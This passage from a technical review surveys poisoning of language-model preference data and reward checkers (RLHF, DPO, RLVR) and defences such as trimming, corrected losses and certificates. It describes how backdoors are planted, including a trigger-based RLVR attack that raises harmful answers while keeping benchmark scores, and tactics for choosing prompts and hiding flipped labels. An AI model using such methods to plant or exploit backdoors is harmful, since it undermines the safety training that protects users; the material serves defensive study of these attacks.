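Common methods for finding poisoned records also did poorly. Pathmanathan and colleagues examined the models' internal representations and gradients, but neither usefully separated poisoned records from clean ones.

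| Experiment | Models | Preference data | Training | Share poisoned | Answers affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rando and Tramèr | Llama 2, 7B and 13B | HH-RLHF, harmlessness | RLHF with PPO | 5% | Triggered prompts |
| Wang and colleagues | LLaMA 7B | PKU-SafeRLHF | RLHF with PPO | 5% | All prompts |
| Wu and colleagues | LLaMA 7B | Safety comparisons | Reward model, then RLHF | 0.3% | Those near the chosen targets |
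| Baumgärtner and colleagues | FLAN-T5, 11B | Stanford Human Preferences; HH-RLHF, helpfulness | RLHF with best-of-32 | 1%; 4.6% | All prompts |
| Pathmanathan and colleagues | Llama 2, Mistral and Gemma, 7B | HH-RLHF, harmlessness | DPO | 0.5% to 5% | Triggered prompts |
| Fu and colleagues | 22 models, 0.5B to 32B | HH-RLHF; UltraFeedback | DPO | 3%; 5% | Triggered prompts |

### Random and chosen errors in automatic checks

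The programs that check answers in training with verifiable rewards also make mistakes, and Gupta and Joshi describe random ones with a single number:

J = 1 − (share of wrong answers accepted) − (share of right answers rejected)

On average, the learner receives the true reward multiplied by J, plus a constant. In the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, multiplying the reward by J has the same effect as dividing β by J. A checker that misjudges 20% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones has a J of 0.6. With β at 0.1, it leads to the same policy as a perfect checker with β at about 0.17.

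Conservatism can make random errors more harmful. In Gupta and Joshi's analysis, a learner with J above zero and no KL penalty learns more slowly but eventually reaches the same accuracy. With the penalty, it settles at a point that depends on J, so longer training may not bring it to that accuracy.

If 5% of labels are wrong at random, J is 0.9 everywhere, but an attacker who reverses the labels on every triggered prompt makes J −1 on those prompts and leaves it at 1 on all others. When J is −1, the same formula favours the worse answer, and does so more strongly as β gets smaller. This agrees with what Pathmanathan and colleagues found when they varied β.

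Errors can also depend on a pattern in the answer, such as a certain word. The policy can then discover the pattern by itself. This happened in the arithmetic experiment of Egashira and colleagues, and accuracy fell almost to zero. Gupta and Joshi report that the damage in that experiment tracked the extra reward from the pattern multiplied by how often the model used it at the start. When the checker made the error only half the time, the model didn't exploit it. An attacker who could plant such an error would therefore do best to reward a habit the reference policy already has.

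### A backdoor without a false reward

In *Backdoors in RLVR*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor without changing the checker. They added 200 prompts, about 2% of the training set on average. Each contained a trigger, a problem with a checkable answer and a harmful request, arranged so that a model that refused the request also lost the reward for the problem. The table shows how often models gave harmful answers to triggered prompts and how well they did on ordinary mathematics problems after training with and without the 200 prompts.

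| Model | Harmful, before training | Harmful, clean training | Harmful, poisoned training | Mathematics, clean training | Mathematics, poisoned training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 13.9% | 15.6% | 67.1% | 64.7 | 65.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 10.1% | 11.2% | 64.3% | 68.5 | 68.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 24.6% | 25.7% | 73.2% | 21.3 | 21.2 |
| Llama3-8B | 9.0% | 10.7% | 75.7% | 37.9 | 38.1 |

On prompts without the trigger, the poisoned models were also about as safe as cleanly trained models. Training on science and programming gave similar results.

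Every reward in this attack is correct, because the model did solve the problem. A guarantee that only limits the number of false labels therefore does not address the attack. The 200 prompts would at least count toward the limit if the guarantee covered changes to whole records.

The starting models already gave harmful answers to some triggered prompts, and training made those answers more common. None of the rates rose more than ninefold, so even the strict rule that no answer may become more than 10 times as likely would have allowed increases of this size. GRPO's clipping limited each update, but small updates added up over five epochs.

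To choose prompts, Guo and colleagues sampled answers from several other open models. They required some of the answers to each prompt to be both harmful and correct on the checkable problem, and preferred prompts whose results varied most. When they dropped that requirement, the rate of harmful answers on one test fell from 59% to 9%. The attack therefore depends on finding requests that similar models sometimes refuse and sometimes grant.

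The number of poisoned prompts mattered more than their share of the data. The same number worked about equally well in training sets of different sizes, as expected if very few clean prompts resemble the triggered ones. Guo and colleagues also planted backdoors through supervised fine-tuning and RLHF. Fine-tuning needed only about 50 examples, but its backdoors generalized less well to new kinds of harmful task. RLHF was the hardest of the three methods to poison, as Rando and Tramèr's results would suggest.

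The attack has a practical weakness because its trigger, a long set of instructions, is easier to search for than a single word.

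## Trimming, loss correction and certificates

The usual tools for finding poisoned records did badly in the experiments on robots and on language models. A trainer who can't find the false labels may still be able to limit their damage. Some defences discard the comparisons that would matter most if they were false, others change the loss, and others build a policy whose decisions a few records cannot alter.

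### Trimming without finding the flips

Trim-K DPO, from Yang and colleagues, removes the K comparisons whose labels could do the most harm, where K is the trainer's upper limit on the number of flips. In their work on attacks, Yang and colleagues showed that flipping a label causes a fixed shift in the DPO gradient of a log-linear policy. Trim-K DPO scores each comparison by the length of this shift, which the trainer can compute before training. An attacker can't lower the score by flipping the label, because a flip reverses the shift without changing its length.

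Soft-Trim-K keeps every comparison but gives less weight to the K with the highest scores. In the main experiment K was 48,000, and the weights rose from 0.09 for the highest score to almost 1 for the 48,000th.

Trimming leaves two sources of error. Discarding comparisons biases the gradient even when nobody has attacked, and flipped comparisons with lower scores stay in the data. Let s(j) be the jth highest score and N the number of comparisons. At most K flips survive, none with a score above s(K+1), so they shift the average gradient by at most

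K × s(K+1) / (N − K)

The bias from discarding comparisons is at most

(K × s(K+1) + s(1) + … + s(K)) / N

The sum of these two limits is a weak guarantee because it is never lower than the worst-case bound without trimming. Without any defence, K flips can shift the average gradient by at most (s(1) + … + s(K))/N, and the second limit already includes this amount. Trimming helps only if the actual bias is much smaller than its limit, and that depends on how closely the discarded comparisons resemble the rest.

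### A test with 48,000 false labels

Yang and colleagues trained log-linear policies on 160,000 comparisons from Stanford Human Preferences, with β = 1 and 30% of the labels flipped. In one condition they chose the flips at random. In another, a "top-impact" attack flipped the comparisons with the highest scores. In the third, a targeted attack chose flips that would push the policy away from the reference policy in the direction opposite to honest training.

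They ran each defence with and without regularisation, which here penalises the squared distance between the policy's parameters and the reference policy's. The penalty makes the learner more conservative, so the comparison shows what trimming adds to conservatism. The table gives the average KL divergence between the policy DPO learns from clean labels and the policy under test. Lower is better, though the divergence measures only distance from the clean policy, not answer quality.

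| Method | No attack, K = 0 | Random flips | Top-impact attack | Targeted attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0 | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| DPO, regularised | 0.069 | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Trim-K | 0 | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Trim-K, regularised | 0.069 | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
| Soft-Trim-K | 0 | 0.037 | 0.064 | 0.320 |
| Soft-Trim-K, regularised | 0.069 | 0.089 | 0.093 | 0.123 |

Trim-K cut the divergence under the top-impact attack from 0.155 to 0.018. This attack is the best possible case for Trim-K, because it flips exactly the comparisons that Trim-K removes. Trim-K also ended at 0.018 on clean labels with the same K, so the remaining divergence comes entirely from having less data. Adding regularisation raised the divergence to 0.080, because it held the policy near the reference policy when all the remaining labels were correct.

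Under the targeted attack, trimming alone did more harm than good. It removed the 48,000 comparisons with the highest scores, which included only 42% of the flipped ones. Choosing 48,000 at random from the comparisons the attacker could use would have caught about 38%, since roughly 35,000 comparisons have two answers with identical features and were no use to the attacker. Trimming reduced the share of false labels only from 30% to 25% and discarded nearly 28,000 unflipped comparisons that had a strong influence on training.

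Regularisation lowered the divergence from 0.289 to 0.130, and adding Trim-K lowered it by a further 9.3%, to 0.118. Regularisation alone achieved about 93% of the combined improvement. Trim-K's scores made some difference, since removing the same number of comparisons at random gave a divergence of about 0.127.

A small neural policy with eight hidden units gave a similar pattern. Trimming lowered the regularised learner's divergence by 18.7% under a targeted attack but raised the unregularised learner's. Yang and colleagues have not tested the method on a full language model.

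### Small attacks and a misjudged K

A 30% attack is far larger than most of the attacks on language models described earlier. In another experiment, Yang and colleagues varied the size of the targeted attack on 6,000 comparisons. The divergences in that experiment cover only two answers per prompt, so they aren't comparable with those above.

| Labels flipped | DPO | DPO, regularised | Trim-K | Trim-K, regularised |
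|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.015 | 0.030 | 0.018 | 0.030 |
| 10% | 0.035 | 0.034 | 0.042 | 0.034 |
| 20% | 0.076 | 0.040 | 0.087 | 0.038 |
| 30% | 0.110 | 0.043 | 0.126 | 0.039 |

With 5% of labels flipped, regularisation doubled the divergence, so it did more harm than the attack. On HH-RLHF data, regularisation was still harmful with 10% flipped. None of these tests used a trigger, and a trigger's effect would barely show in an average over ordinary prompts.

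The guarantee fails if K is too small, but setting K too large wastes honest data. With no attack and K set to 48,000, the divergence was 0.018 for Trim-K and 0.007 for Soft-Trim-K.

The researchers tried values of K from zero to 32% of the data against a true attack of 20%. On Stanford Human Preferences, regularised Trim-K hardly changed, from 0.039 to 0.036, while unregularised Trim-K got worse, from 0.074 to 0.089. They also selected the K that brought each policy closest to the clean one on held-out prompts. For unregularised Trim-K, this was zero in eight of nine runs. A real trainer couldn't select K this way, because it requires the clean policy.

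### Reversing random flips

Robust DPO, the corrected loss of Chowdhury and colleagues, keeps all the data and tries to undo random flips at a known rate p. If a share q of the labels on a pair of answers favours answer A, the policy predicts that preference not with probability q, as under ordinary DPO, but with probability

(q − p) / (1 − 2p)

This multiplies the share's distance from 50% by 1/(1 − 2p), which is 2.5 at a flip rate of 30%.

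The correction undoes random flips but can worsen the effect of deliberately chosen ones, as in the earlier example of 10,000 labels. If false labels bring A's share down to 40%, the correction lowers it further, to 25%. If the share falls below 30%, the formula gives a negative number and the loss has no minimum, so training keeps making B more likely relative to A for as long as it runs.

Chowdhury and colleagues explain the effect through gradient weights. In ordinary DPO, each label's gradient has a weight between 0 and 1, which approaches zero as the policy comes to agree with the label. Robust DPO adds a constant p/(1 − 2p) to every weight, where p is the flip rate, so the constant is 0.75 when 30% of labels are flipped. If the flips are random, the true labels outnumber the false ones and outweigh them. But an attacker who chooses the flips can concentrate them so that they outnumber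 the true labels in the places targeted. The constant also works against the KL penalty, because it keeps pushing the policy toward a label after the policy has fitted it.

Chowdhury and colleagues tested robust DPO by training GPT2-large to write positive film reviews with 40% of the labels flipped at random. Robust DPO reached an average sentiment score of 0.99, as high as DPO with clean labels, while ordinary DPO on the flipped labels reached 0.88. Applying the correction to the reward model in RLHF raised the score from 0.78 to 0.94.

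The results of Yang and colleagues, from the experiment with 160,000 comparisons, show what happens when the flips aren't random:

| Loss | No attack | Random flips | Top-impact attack | Targeted attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0 | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| Robust DPO | 0 | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
| Dr. DPO | about 0 | 0.082 | 0.423 | 1.066 |
| WDPO | 0.096 | 0.098 | 0.101 | 0.103 |

Robust DPO was the best method against random flips, but it nearly quadrupled the damage from the targeted attack, even when given the correct flip rate.

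*Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024) introduces Dr. DPO, which gives less weight to labels that are unlikely under the current policy. This can suppress scattered errors. But once false labels have moved the policy far enough, the correct labels become the unlikely ones, and Dr. DPO gives them less weight.

WDPO was designed to handle differences between training data and later use. In this experiment it acts as another penalty on distance from the reference policy, and the penalty is larger when the labels contradict the policy. It had the lowest divergence of any method under the targeted attack (0.103) without trimming or correcting anything, but its divergence was nearly as high (0.096) when the labels were clean.

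An older variant, conservative DPO, adds the reversed label's loss instead of subtracting it, and trains on (1 − p)L + pL′. For a pair with only one label, this loss is lowest when the policy predicts that label with probability 1 − p, whereas ordinary DPO pushes the probability towards 1. With p = 0.1, the odds between the two answers change by a factor of 9 at β = 1 and 3.5 billion at β = 0.1, so β regains some of the influence it loses when pairs have single labels. Jian and Yang (2026), in *TPO*, consider an adversary who can reverse each label with a limited probability. Their worst-case loss equals conservative DPO's wherever the policy already agrees with the label. In the film review test, though, conservative DPO scored 0.83, below ordinary DPO. Yang and colleagues did not include it in their tests of chosen flips.

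### Discounting or reversing suspicious labels

Ordinary DPO gives the most weight to the labels that most contradict the policy. If the policy gives a label a probability of 1%, the label's weight is 0.99. *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* (Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne, 2025) proves that neither DPO nor robust DPO fully discounts such a label, however extreme the contradiction. Its alternative, Hölder-DPO, multiplies the weight by the label's predicted probability raised to a power γ. At γ = 1, the weight in this example falls from 0.99 to about 0.01. The method can also estimate how many labels are false and which ones, provided a policy trained on clean data would give nearly all the false labels a negligible probability.

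Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, go further and let training reverse a label. Each comparison has a reliability weight. A weight of 1 keeps the label, ½ removes its effect and 0 reverses it. Training starts from an ordinary DPO fit, then alternates between lowering the weights of labels that strongly contradict the policy and refitting the policy. In a language-model test with 10% to 30% of labels flipped, the win rate did not fall as the flip rate rose, and it was higher than DPO achieved with clean labels.

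These methods need a policy that is already roughly right. Fujisawa and colleagues analyse how a false label influences a policy fitted to clean data, and Luo and colleagues' proof requires the initial fit to point in the right direction. An attack that reverses the initial fit would make honest labels look suspicious. Dr. DPO weights labels in much the same way as Hölder-DPO, and its result under the targeted attack suggests that this can happen.

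There is also a limit to what any method can learn from one label. Suppose the trainer knows the true reward gap d between two answers, and a label is as likely to be flipped as not. Luo and colleagues prove that the trainer will misjudge whether it was flipped with probability at least

1 / (1 + exp(d))

Honest annotators pick the lower-reward answer 27% of the time when the reward gap is 1 and 5% of the time when it is 3. Identifying every flipped label among n comparisons requires gaps of about log n, which is 12 for 160,000 comparisons. An attacker can therefore hide flips among comparisons with small gaps. Those flips can still harm a log-linear policy, because the gradient shift depends on the answers' features and not on the size of the reward gap.

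### Votes that a few records cannot overturn

A certificate is a proof that no attack up to a certain size could have changed a decision. *COPA* obtains certificates for offline RL by dividing the data. A fixed hash function assigns each trajectory to one of, say, 50 groups, based only on the trajectory's contents. The trainer fits a separate policy to each group, and the 50 policies vote on the action in each state.

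Suppose 38 policies vote to brake and 12 to accelerate. Adding or removing one trajectory affects only one group, so it changes at most one vote. At worst, twelve changes leave braking ahead by 26 to 24, while a thirteenth could produce a tie, so the certified size is 12. Replacing a trajectory counts as two changes because the new version may belong to a different group. The certificate therefore covers up to six trajectories with falsified rewards, however large the false rewards are.

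The argument also works in reverse, so a trainer can compute the certificate from data that may already be poisoned. If the true dataset is within 12 changes of the recorded one, the policies trained on it would also have chosen to brake. But the trainer can't tell from the certificate whether the attack was larger than that. In the falsified clinic table, drug B leads by 0.06 and each label moves an average by 1/500, so putting it ahead would have taken at least 30 false labels. That bound is correct, but it doesn't rule out the actual attack, which changed 80 labels.

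If the data is divided into 50 groups, even a unanimous vote can certify only about 25 changes. More groups raise that limit but leave each policy with less data. One variant of *COPA* adds up votes from several recent states to get larger margins. This helped in the Atari game Freeway, where the right action rarely changes from one moment to the next, but often didn't help in Breakout.

*COPA* also gives a lower bound on the total return. It lists every action that an attack of a given size could produce in each state, follows all the resulting paths and takes the lowest return. This requires a deterministic environment and discrete actions, and the number of paths grows exponentially.

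Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, avoid these restrictions by adding random noise to every training update instead of dividing the data. Differential privacy, a theory developed to protect personal records, limits how much a few records can then change the probability of any training outcome. If a is the privacy loss for a given number of changed records, b the largest possible return and δ a small probability, then

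expected return after poisoning ≥ exp(−a) × (expected return without poisoning − bδ)

Ignoring the δ term, the attacker can at most halve the return if a is below 0.69. To certify individual actions, the trainer repeats the noisy training 50 times and takes a vote among the resulting policies.

The table gives the average certified size per decision for agents trained with DQN, a standard value-learning algorithm. Each dataset contains two million records, split into 976 trajectories for Freeway and 3,648 for Breakout.

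| Game and defence | Return without an attack | Changed trajectories | Changed single records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway, none | 20.1 | none | none |
| Freeway, *COPA* | 16.4 | 10.1 | not available |
| Freeway, noise level 2 | 16.6 | 58.7 | 145.5 |
| Freeway, noise level 3 | 16.0 | 102.4 | 160.0 |
| Breakout, none | 385.4 | none | none |
| Breakout, *COPA* | 325.7 | 6.6 | not available |
| Breakout, noise level 1.5 | 320.8 | 7.6 | 7.9 |
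| Breakout, noise level 2 | 268.4 | 16.9 | 17.7 |

At a similar return, the noise-based method certified nearly six times as many trajectories as *COPA* in Freeway but only slightly more in Breakout. The highest figure for Freeway is about 10% of all trajectories. But an attacker who can edit rewards anywhere in the database can spread the changes across many trajectories, and 160 single records are only 0.008% of the data.

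Liu and colleagues also certify that the expected return falls by less than half when an attacker poisons up to 7.17% of trajectories in Freeway, or 2.05% in Breakout. They compare the Freeway result with 0.008% for *COPA*. Since 0.008% of 976 trajectories is less than one trajectory, that figure probably comes from a larger dataset, and the ratio of the two percentages is not a fair measure of progress.

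DQN has no built-in pessimism, so the Atari results don't show what certificates add to a conservative learner. The one test with such a learner used implicit Q-learning on HalfCheetah. Adding noise provided a certified lower limit on the return, but reduced the return itself from 96.5 to between 83.4 and 90.5, depending on the noise level. Liu and colleagues did not run a less conservative algorithm on the same task, so it is unknown whether conservatism makes certificates larger.
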